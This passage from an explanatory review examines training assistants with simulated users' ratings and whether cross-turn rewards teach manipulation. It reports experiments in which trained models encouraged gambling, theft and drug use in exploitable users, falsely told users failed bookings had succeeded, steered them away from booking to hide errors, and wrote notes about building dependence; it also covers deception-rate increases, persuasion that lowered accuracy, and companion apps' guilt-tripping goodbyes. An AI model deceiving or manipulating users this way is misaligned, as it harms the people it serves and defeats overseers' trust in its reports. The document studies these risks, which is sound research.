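The team also replaced the simulated user with real people in two guessing games. In one, where the player has to work out what the user is thinking of, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.56 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o tended to reply with just "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. Later studies of general assistance found the opposite problem, with simulated users being more forthcoming than people.

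### How realistic the simulated user has to be

Most projects of this kind simulate the user by instructing an ordinary chat model to act like one. Chat models are unusually easy to help because they write clearly, cooperate and stay on topic. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark with real users, but 82–84% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. An assistant trained with such simulated users gets little practice with people who are vague or impatient, or who change their minds.

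Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this affects the trained assistant. They trained several assistants from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, changing only the simulated user. For some, the simulated user was a chat model instructed to role-play, in three versions of increasing realism. For another, it was a model the team had fine-tuned on what real people wrote to ChatGPT in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. All the simulated users had 14 billion parameters.

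Each conversation lasted up to five turns. Two language models, given a summary of the user's goal that the assistant never saw, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of the two scores. Training used GRPO on whole conversations instead of single replies.

For comparison, the team trained another assistant on single responses, using the same judges, scoring guide and algorithm. The conversation histories came from real WildChat conversations, and the reward for each response was only that response's own score.

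The table compares this assistant with two of the assistants trained on whole conversations. The first row gives results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes only the last response in each, and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The remaining rows give judges' scores, out of 100, for whole conversations with different simulated users.

| Test | Single-response training | Whole conversations, best role-playing user | Whole conversations, fine-tuned user |
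|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench requirements met | 61.0% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| conversations with the simplest role-playing user | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| conversations with the fine-tuned user | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| conversations with a second fine-tuned user, absent from training | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

With a role-playing user, training on whole conversations did worse than single-response training on most of these tests. With the fine-tuned user, it was level on WildBench, where the single-response assistant won 49.3% of direct comparisons. It was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points in conversations with all five simulated users the team tried. WildBench suits the single-response assistant because it supplies a fixed history and gives no credit for a question that would have improved a later response. The conversation tests suit the assistants trained on whole conversations because those assistants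 were also trained on a score for the whole conversation.

Increasing the role-playing user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought no statistically significant gain for the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned user model did help. Suh and colleagues also found that role-playing user models almost never ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned one usually stopped when the real person had. An assistant that trains with simulated users that never leave may not learn that asking too many questions can drive a user away.

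These results don't isolate the effect of credit across turns. The single-response assistant differed from the others in both its credit rule and who wrote its histories, and the two differences may have opposite effects. A cleaner test would have a policy hold whole conversations with the fine-tuned user in both conditions, varying only whether later scores count towards earlier responses.

The team then ran a study in which 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. At every turn, the participant chose between the two assistants' responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen response for at least five turns. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the original model 58.1% of the time, and over the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user 57.3% of the time.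 The assistant trained with the role-playing user was no better than the original, with participants preferring it 50.6% of the time.

The study didn't include the assistant trained on single responses, so only automated tests support the claim that training on whole conversations can match or beat training on single responses. The study's design would also have hidden much of the benefit of foresight. Both assistants replied to the same history, so if one asked a useful question, the other could use the answer just as well. And if the participant didn't immediately prefer the question, the conversation would continue from the other response. Bai and colleagues' shared conversations hid the benefit of flattery in much the same way.

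### When the simulated user also gives the ratings

In October 2026, Naous and colleagues at Google Research and Georgia Tech reported on simulated users that rate the assistant themselves. They started from WildChat, which contains people's messages but not how satisfied they were. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate each user message, based on its context, with a likely first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few other notes. They then trained Gemma 3 models to produce this hidden evaluation before each user message.

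The ratings are rough but somewhat informative. On a separate set of 909 conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulated user's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for an untrained model of the same size instructed to play a user.

Naous and colleagues used these simulated users to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Each practice conversation had three turns, and the reward was the mean of the three turn ratings. Training again used GRPO, in groups of eight conversations with the same opening. The ratings came from either the simulated user or an outside judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

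| Simulated user | Source of the ratings | WildBench requirements met | Training computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| instructed to role-play | judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| instructed to role-play | simulated user | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| trained on user messages only | judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| trained on messages and evaluations | judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
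| trained on messages and evaluations | simulated user | 41.4% | 2.5 |

The simulated user's own ratings gave the best result, but only 0.36 percentage points above the judge's. The standard deviations, 0.63 and 0.97 points, come from repeated sampling of the same trained assistants, so they leave out variation between training runs. Naous and colleagues describe the user's ratings as on a par with the judge's or slightly better. The clear advantage of the user's ratings is that training without the judge took less than half the computation. A judge with 3 billion parameters would also need less computation, but the assistant trained with it met only 34.8% of the requirements.

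That saving gives developers a practical reason to let the simulated user do the rating, but doing so changes whom the assistant benefits from influencing. With a mean over three turns, a third of the last rating counts towards the first response, whether the simulated user or an outside judge gives the ratings. A policy may be able to exploit an outside judge's biases, but the assistant isn't talking to the judge. When the simulated user does the rating, the assistant addresses its first response to the same party that will rate the second and third. This setup has the same structure as Carroll and colleagues' real-time objective, and the same incentive to make the user more generous.

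Keeping the simulated user's parameters fixed during training doesn't prevent this, because its ratings depend on the conversation so far and it writes a first-person thought before each one. If friendly remarks in the first turn lead to more contented thoughts in the second, the ratings can rise even if the advice is no better. Whether these simulated users would respond that way depends on what they learned from WildChat, where Gemini labelled only 1.3% of user reactions as praise. The experiment included no test for this effect, and WildBench could hardly reveal it, because the assistant writes only one response there, to a conversation history written by others.

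Another weakness is that the rating instructions limit the simulated user's thoughts to what a person could notice at a glance, such as the format or a missing part of the answer, and leave out facts that users can't realistically check. This makes the simulated user more lifelike, but it also lets a confident mistake earn full marks, as it might from a real user.

Phan and colleagues found another use for a simulated user's hidden reactions. After each of the assistant's responses, their simulated user writes a private thought and a public message. A "coach" turns both into short notes on how the assistant could have anticipated the user's needs. A copy of the assistant that has read the notes then reassesses the original response word by word, and training moves the assistant towards those assessments. The deployed assistant never sees the notes. Adding this coaching to ordinary rewards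 for completing tasks improved results with all nine simulated users tested.

In that arrangement, the user's reaction to a response affects how training changes the response, even without a rating. Notes about a missing delivery date would teach the assistant to be useful. Notes drawn from private thoughts could also teach it what a user likes to hear, so the effect depends on what the coach writes.

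### What developers have disclosed

Researchers at Google and Meta have published methods for training on simulated conversations, but a published method doesn't show how a company trains the assistant it sells. Naous and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial assistants. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update is about a deployed product, but it describes rewards for individual responses in a single update, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or its competitors now use conversation-level rewards. To settle this for a particular assistant, its developer would have to disclose how many turns the training conversations last, who or what rates them, and which responses the reward is applied to.

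## Experiments on models trained with simulated users' ratings

The researchers who developed these methods mostly wanted better conversations, and they trained their models with reasonable simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model with simulated users who had weaknesses, to see whether it would learn to exploit them. Micah Carroll, a joint first author, also led the work on dynamic reward MDPs.

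Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Training also increased harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All four models are much less capable than current assistants.

### A thumbs-up for the whole conversation

Training repeated the following steps until the users' satisfaction stopped rising:

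1. The current model talks to simulated users, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The program combines the ratings into one score per conversation. It gives the top sixteenth of conversations a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only good and bad examples, makes every response in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and every response in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

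The reward is conversation-level, so if a conversation contains two assistant responses, both get the same label, whichever one pleased the user. A high rating for the second response can therefore reinforce the first.

One appendix describes step 3 as summing the ratings, and another describes it as averaging them. Both methods rank conversations of equal length the same way, but the rankings can differ in the booking environment, where the simulated user may leave early. A conversation with one response rated 9 ranks above a conversation with two responses rated 5 if the ratings are averaged, but below it if they are summed (9 versus 10). A sum would therefore also reward the model for keeping the user talking.

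Williams and colleagues built four environments:

| Environment | Responses per conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| therapy talk | 1 | a user wants support for a harmful habit | encourage the habit |
| political questions | 1 | a user prefers answers that match their politics | agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| action advice | 2 | a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | play down the risks |
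| booking assistance | 2 | a booking fails and the user can't see the error | hide the failure |

Only the action advice and booking assistance environments can provide evidence about cross-turn incentives. In the other two, the conversation ends after one response, so there is no later rating to influence.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Almost all of the original Llama model's responses in therapy conversations were sensible. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged gambling, theft and violence. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication taken from work, and the model called this a temporary loan.

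Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward such responses, so they mixed exploitable users with ordinary ones. When a user was overspending, they instructed the rating model to favour approval of the spending if the user was exploitable and advice against it if the user was ordinary. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

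Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This single-turn result is the paper's best-known finding. The model learned which user profiles went with high ratings for encouragement. It didn't make any users gullible and had no later rating to optimise, so per-response myopia doesn't protect against this behaviour. In a follow-up, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red.

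An average score can easily hide harmful behaviour towards exploitable users. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when all users were exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

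Two more follow-ups added a second turn to therapy talk, with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users and no profiles. In one, the users' opening messages gave only faint clues, and the model struggled to tell the two groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. In the other, both groups sent identical opening messages, and the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

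The extra turn gave the model more information about the user, through the user's reply, and made the rating of the second response count towards the first response's score. The model may have learned to get users to reveal more about themselves before deciding how to treat them, or it may just have used information from a reply that they would have sent anyway.

### A harmful choice between two responses

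In action advice, the user is considering something for the first time, such as smoking, gambling or skipping medication, and asks whether it is a good idea. After the assistant responds, GPT-4o-mini reads the conversation and estimates on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely the user is to go ahead. The program then decides at random whether they do, with a probability that rises with the estimate. (The paper's formula is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an estimate of *s*. Applied directly to this scale, it would never give less than 73%, so the program presumably rescales the estimate first.)

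The program tells the simulated user what they decided and how it felt. The user reports this in the next message, the assistant responds again, and GPT-4o-mini rates the response on the user's behalf. Its instructions describe the user as emotional and likely to rate responses based on feelings.

In this simulation, users who take the harmful step enjoy it, and their good mood can raise the next rating. Williams and colleagues admit that this is generally unrealistic, but argue that some real users would have a good experience in the short run and that a model could learn to identify them, as it did in therapy talk.

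In an invented example, users rate a cautious first response 7 and an encouraging one 6. Those who go ahead rate the next response 9, and those who don't rate it 6. If 30% go ahead after caution and 80% after encouragement, the next rating averages 6.9 after caution and 8.4 after encouragement. The average for the conversation is then 6.95 with caution and 7.2 with encouragement. Training therefore favours encouragement, although users rated the encouraging response lower at the time.

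After the model was trained, simulated users took the harmful step much more often, partly because the model had stopped mentioning the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues show the increase in graphs but give no number in the text. The measure is solid because the simulation records each choice, so no judge has to interpret the conversation.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that a model learned to steer users for the sake of a later rating. But encouragement may also have raised the first rating, contrary to the invented numbers, because a curious user may like being told not to worry. Williams and colleagues describe no run in which each response got credit only for its own rating, so the two explanations can't be separated.

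The experiments lack a control run that keeps the same users, two turns and ratings but labels each response only by its own rating. If users made harmful choices just as often in that run, the immediate rating would be enough to explain the result. If they made them less often, the difference would measure the effect of cross-turn credit.

Williams and colleagues also tested the model trained on action advice in the booking task, an environment it had never trained in. It consistently told users that failed bookings had gone through. So at least part of what it learned was a general tendency to mislead people, which needn't involve any plan for the user's next decision.

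### Failed bookings and a filter that backfired

In booking assistance, the model takes over partway through a conversation. The user has given the details of a trip or an event, and the booking tool has returned an error that the user can't see. The model writes the next two responses to the simulated user, who dislikes hearing about errors.

The trained model responded to this in three ways. It claimed the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

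A false claim of success gets a good rating immediately because the user believes it, so the model can learn to make such claims without credit from later turns. Casting doubt on the trip may also improve the immediate rating, since the user hears nothing about an error. It could improve the next turn's rating too, because a user who has lost interest in the trip won't ask for a confirmation that the assistant can't supply.

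Williams and colleagues tried to remove the bad behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard those with harmful responses before each round of training. They gave this filter a lot of help in the booking environment, telling it that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deceptive. The model then stopped falsely claiming success and instead nudged users away from booking.

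In one test, a flight search failed for a user who was planning a trip to Bali and had mentioned being nervous about monkeys. The model trained with the filter wrote in its private notes that it would encourage the user to consider dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, but it did not mention the failed search there.

The environment may have made this behaviour easy to find. The program that generated the situations added an instruction to the tool's error message not to suggest booking after an error. The assistant's instructions also stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant told them. A model that changed the subject or proposed something else was therefore partly following instructions.

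The result still shows a weakness in this kind of filtering. A doubt about the weather is harder to spot in a transcript than a false statement because it looks like ordinary conversation, and the harm comes from what the user then decides. In both two-turn environments, the filter let much of the problematic behaviour through. It did better on therapy conversations and political questions, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, and none was clearly the best.

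Like the action-advice experiment, the booking experiments always gave both responses the same label, so they can't show whether the nudging depended on credit from the later turn.

### Motives in the private notes

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained on therapy talk to write out its reasoning before responding. While encouraging a restaurant owner to take methamphetamine, it wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When a user wanted an expensive handbag, it wrote that its aim was "a strong and dependent relationship".

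These notes read like a long-term plan for keeping a user, even though the therapy-talk training never rewarded the model for a return visit or a later rating, because every conversation ended after a single response. The training also did not use such notes, and the instructions for writing them pressed the model to keep asking why it wanted each of its goals. The model could have been imitating the motives of a manipulative therapist, much as a base model can imitate a salesperson.

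Motives like these were rare. The notes usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and caution that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its response.

### Ten steps with no extra harm

In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and conclude that their multi-step method was not a good enough optimiser. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. They give no figures for these runs and don't name the environments.

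Their explanation is plausible, because shared credit is noisier in longer conversations. If the ratings vary independently and by the same amount, a response's own rating accounts for half of the variation in the average score over two turns, but only a tenth over ten turns. With the usual settings, the program also had only ten good and ten bad examples from every 160 conversations.

The null result also fits a more reassuring view, that a cross-turn incentive can exist but be too weak, or too hard to learn, to make much difference in practice. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the learner would fail to pursue the incentive. Flattery and false reassurance get high ratings immediately, so a model can satisfy exploitable users without steering them over ten turns. A company that used the same method would presumably have run into the same difficulty.

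The rate of harmful responses may also have had little room to increase. In the worst therapy situations, one-turn training already made nearly every response harmful. If the longer runs used those situations, they could hardly have raised the rate, although they might have produced a different kind of influence.

Instability makes the result weak evidence for the reassuring view. The evidence would be stronger if the same ten-step training had taught the model a useful skill that takes several turns, such as asking a question and using the answer well. Without that check, the result may only show that the method was bad at learning anything over ten turns. Later projects have successfully trained assistants on whole conversations of three to five turns, so repeating the experiment with exploitable users and a better method would now be more informative.

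### Biased users in longer conversations

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with open-ended, multi-turn therapy conversations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the therapist and GPT-4o-mini played the users. Some users were "biased", with an outlook that could lead them to reward unethical advice.

The simulated user rated every response at the end of the conversation. Hu and colleagues then ranked about 20,000 conversations by score. They trained one version of the model to imitate the top 10,000 and another with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, using the top 10,000 as good examples and the bottom 10,000 as bad ones. Because they selected whole conversations, an early response could get credit for later ratings, as in Williams and colleagues' two-turn environments.

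The trained models were evaluated on DeceptionBench, which tests for cases where a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning and beliefs. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%.

| Share of biased users | Deception after imitation | Deception after Kahneman-Tversky optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
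| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that 10% of biased users is enough to make the model more deceptive, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 200 scored answers per model, so the increase between the first two rows is only about five answers. The rate also falls again at 20%. The increase is clearer when half or all of the users are biased, especially after imitation.

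DeceptionBench measures a model's general honesty under pressure, not whether it prepares users to give better ratings. The experiment therefore supports the finding that training on the approval of the wrong users can make a model less honest elsewhere. The experiment didn't include a version in which each response was rewarded only for its own rating, so it can't show whether conversation length contributed.

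Neither team tested its models on real users. Williams and colleagues considered repeated deployment too costly and ethically doubtful in these settings, and Hu and colleagues add that truly biased users would be hard to recruit. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them. This result makes it more plausible that real raters can be exploited, but the study covered answers to factual and programming questions and did not test how one response affects the rating of the next.

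### Four replies scored by a reward model

In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiments, the ratings come from a reward model, not from the user. The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, is also larger and much newer than the Llama models.

When Baldo and colleagues trained on single responses, they ran into a familiar problem. The reward model's scores kept rising, but performance on MindEval, a separate test in which a judge rates whole counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. They thought longer conversations during training might help. A reward model given only one new reply can't detect that the policy starts most of its replies with "Okay", but it might penalise the habit if the conversation history already contained several examples.

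They therefore let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, and every reply got credit for the average score.

Again, MindEval performance improved at first and then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. To counter this, Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for bad habits during training and write a penalty for each one. In the multi-turn run it wrote 13 penalties, some for the same habits as in single-response training, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a choice of ready-made answers. With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

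None of the 13 penalties covers openings such as "Okay", although one of the 20 from single-response training does. Perhaps the reward model did mark down the repetition once its input included it. But the list depends on which patterns the language model happened to identify, and Baldo and colleagues don't report how often the multi-turn policy used the word.

The experiment shows that training on whole conversations doesn't stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. It is much weaker evidence on whether assigning credit across turns creates new problems, because the single-response and multi-turn runs differed in who wrote the histories as well as in the credit rule. Suh and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

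The list of penalties could also have missed any strategy that spans several turns, because Baldo and colleagues' instructions required each flaw to be recognisable from a single reply and the conversation before it. Two of the multi-turn penalties concern excessive praise, but they treat it as a fault in the reply that contains it. The penalty would have been the same if the policy had learned to praise patients early because this led to higher-scoring replies later.

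## Rewards for persuasion, sales, mood and engagement

In the experiments described so far, training rewarded approval, and researchers then had to work out whether a model had gained it by influencing the user. Other projects reward the influence itself, giving the model a higher reward when a customer pays more, someone's opinion changes, a user's mood improves or a user keeps talking. Because influence is the assigned task, these projects show how easily training can teach it and which tactics models learn. Applying the results to assistants trained for general approval requires a further argument.

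### Selling a car

LMRL-Gym, a 2023 collection of multi-turn tasks for training language models, includes one in which the model plays a car dealer and tries to sell a car for as much as possible. Lang and colleagues used this task as a second test of Multi-turn Preference Optimization, their method for learning from comparisons of whole conversations. Another language model played the customer. If the two agreed on a sale, a third model extracted the price from the conversation. That price was the reward, so the customer's opinion of the dealer mattered only if it affected the price.

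A dealer's high opening price shows why the team wanted to judge whole conversations. Someone rating that response alone could mark it down as a mistake, but it can be part of a plan that ends in a better sale.

The experiment tested whether a dealer model could be trained without the price. In one version, ordinary reinforcement learning used the price directly and reached an average reward of 58.4. Multi-turn Preference Optimization used only the winner of each comparison between two conversations, with the more expensive sale more likely to win, and reached 57.1. In another version, Multi-turn Preference Optimization and multi-turn RLHF each first learned a model of the judge from a fixed set of comparisons. They reached 58.6 and 53.2, respectively.

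So training the dealer on comparisons worked about as well as training it on prices. A developer could train a model to influence people without ever measuring the influence, as long as the judge tends to prefer the conversations in which it worked. The test of the two methods didn't include an untrained dealer or one trained turn by turn, so it doesn't show how much training raised prices or whether credit across turns was necessary. The price also doesn't show whether the dealer explained the car's merits or pressured the customer. The experiment used small T5 models and had no human buyers.

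### Changing political opinions

Experiments with real people give a better idea of how much a conversation can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They stated their opinions before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The measured effect is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

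GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a single 200-word message. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

The team tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They also used another 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted, at each turn, how far the person's opinion would move. With new participants, the chat model wrote at least 12 candidate responses per turn, and the program sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

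The second method resembles the learned forecast that Jiang and colleagues used for negotiation. The program picks one response at a time, but participants stated their opinions only before and after the conversation, so the score for an early response presumably reflects what tended to follow it. Here the program used the scores only to select responses, not to change the chat model's parameters.

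With two Llama 3.1 models, selection by the reward model added 2.3 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. A conversation can succeed for reasons unrelated to most of its responses, so copying all of them may be a poor way to learn which ones mattered. Selection added only 0.6 points on average for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent responses, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

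The most effective tactic was to supply a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Selection by the reward model also increased the number of factual claims, by about one per conversation in the Llama models.

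Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. A reward for changing opinions doesn't prevent this, because a false claim that the listener believes earns the same reward as a true one. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, far more than most people could check while talking.

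*UserRL* (Qian et al.) includes a persuasion task in which the assistant has to argue against a claim that the simulated user believes. The task has no correct answer and is complete when the user's attitude has changed.

The best-performing reward rule in that project gives less reward for later success. This makes sense for booking a trip, where a quick result saves the user time, but in persuasion it rewards the assistant for leaving the user less time to think. The averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show how well the models learned to persuade.

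### Making users feel better

A reward for mood is closer to ordinary approval, since a contented user is likely to rate responses generously. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to comfort simulated users. Each user has a personality, background, goal and hidden intention. After every response, the simulator reasons about how the response made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the final emotion score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation. An early response can therefore earn credit for improving the user's mood later.

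The model's instructions gave it the same aim, to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The better of the two templates tried made the model write out its thoughts before responding. With that template, the model's score on a benchmark of emotional conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Scores on mathematics, coding and following instructions changed little.

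The benchmark used the same kind of simulated user as training did, so the gain shows that the model learned to raise this emotion score. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out each change in emotion through set reasoning steps. Readers can use these steps to trace why the score changed, but not to verify that the user is better off.

The team also found that praise and deeper expressions of empathy became much more common during training, with the latter rising more than eightfold in the best run. Advice stayed rare, although it began to improve the user's mood when given. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow problem-solving to real empathy, and it may be for someone who wants to talk about a bad day. The same habits could harm the café owner about to sign an expensive lease, because a warning about the rent might lower the owner's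 mood, which the model is trained to improve.

Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained models with a more demanding simulated user, which revealed less about its feelings and accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52%. The best model's score dropped from 79.2 to 66.4. Models trained with the easier user did better even when tested with the demanding one. The team's explanation is that a strict user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Developers therefore have some reason to train with users who are easy to please, even though a more demanding user might seem to protect against easy praise.

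### Credit for each change of mood

A reward for the final mood doesn't identify which response improved it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use the simulator's turn-by-turn updates for this purpose. Their simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion, *a*, and one for the relationship, *t*, which covers the user's trust in the model and willingness to engage with it. The extra reward for a response depends on how both scores change after it:

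$$r_\tau^{\text{proc}} = \frac{\Delta t_\tau - \Delta a_\tau}{200}$$

The credit for response number τ combines this with the result of the whole conversation:

$$A_\tau = A^{\text{trace}} + \alpha\left(r_\tau^{\text{proc}} - \bar{r}^{\text{proc}}\right)$$

The first term compares a conversation's final outcome with those of other conversations from the same scenario, and every response in the conversation receives it. The second term is each response's reward minus the conversation's average. These differences add up to zero, so the second term only moves credit between responses. Zhu and colleagues set α to 15.

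Suppose a conversation of three responses ends better than most, so the first term is 0.5. The first response is a warning that raises negative emotion by 4 points and leaves the relationship unchanged, for a reward of −0.02. Each of the next two lowers negative emotion by 4 points and improves the relationship by 4, for a reward of 0.04. The average reward is 0.02, so the warning's credit is 0.5 + 15 × (−0.04) = −0.1, and the other two get 0.8 each. Training then discourages the warning even though the conversation ended well. Without the second term, all three responses would have received 0.5.

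Turn-level credit of this kind doesn't remove the cross-turn incentive, because every response's reward still depends on the final mood. It also adds a preference for responses that please immediately. Whether that makes flattery more or less likely depends on whether the flattery works at once or only after several turns.

Training with this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's benchmark score from −22.4 to +22.4. A score of 0 means the user's state hasn't changed, and 100 means it has reached a realistic target. Without the turn-by-turn rewards, the model reached only −4.9. With a simulated user based on a different model that wasn't used in training, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6.

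In one of the four kinds of scenario, called "defense", the user pushes the model to give up a boundary, and the model should stay firm while calming them. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, including leading commercial ones, left the user in a worse state than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored −14.6 in these scenarios, compared with +56.5 at comforting a distressed user. Training raised the Qwen model's defense score from −21.4 to +0.2.

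In the sample conversations the team read, the commercial assistants often kept the boundary too rigidly or answered with long, polite templates that missed the user's concern. These samples don't suggest that the low scores came from giving in. The outcome formula has no separate term for whether the model kept its boundary. It caps the reward once the user reaches the target state, which for these scenarios falls short of full satisfaction, so pleasing the user further doesn't increase the outcome reward. But a model might still reach the target by giving in, if the simulated user responded well to that.

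### Keeping users in the conversation

Lang and colleagues cite *Rewarding chatbots for real-world engagement with millions of users* (Robert Irvine and others, 2023) as an example of multi-turn dialogue. Irvine's team scored single responses by signs that the user would continue the conversation, and measured the effects on conversation length and retention. Each score applies to one response but depends on what the user does next. The method can therefore look myopic, as Jiang and colleagues' forecast can, even though it rewards a response for its effect on the user's later behaviour.

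A single sentence can have a large effect on whether people stay in a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. A language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across Replika, Character.ai, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced none.

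De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

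| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

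The hint kept people talking by making them curious. After all five lines, part of the increase in messages came from anger, as people stopped to object. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed, and in 250 of the continued conversations, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

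Rewarding engagement would favor the hint far more than rewarding approval would. If each further message earned a point, the hint would earn about 15 times as much as a neutral goodbye. But in the further experiment, participants who saw the hint didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a neutral goodbye. Training on ratings of how pleasant the chat was would therefore have done little to favor the hint.

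De Freitas and colleagues don't show that training on engagement produced these replies. They leave open whether the replies result from optimisation, the developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A chatbot could also copy the behaviour from fiction, where clinging lovers are common. Flourish shows that companion apps don't have to reply this way, but the apps differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause.

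### From persuasion on request to ordinary help

Rewarding a model for results can make it better at changing what people think and feel, and a user's ratings depend partly on what they think and feel. If the ratings of later responses also reward earlier ones, training for approval might teach an ordinary assistant to change what users think and feel so that they rate it higher.

One reply is that a persuader is rewarded only if the other person changes their mind, whereas an assistant can get good ratings by answering well, without changing the user's opinions or mood. For most requests, answering well is also the easier way to get good ratings.

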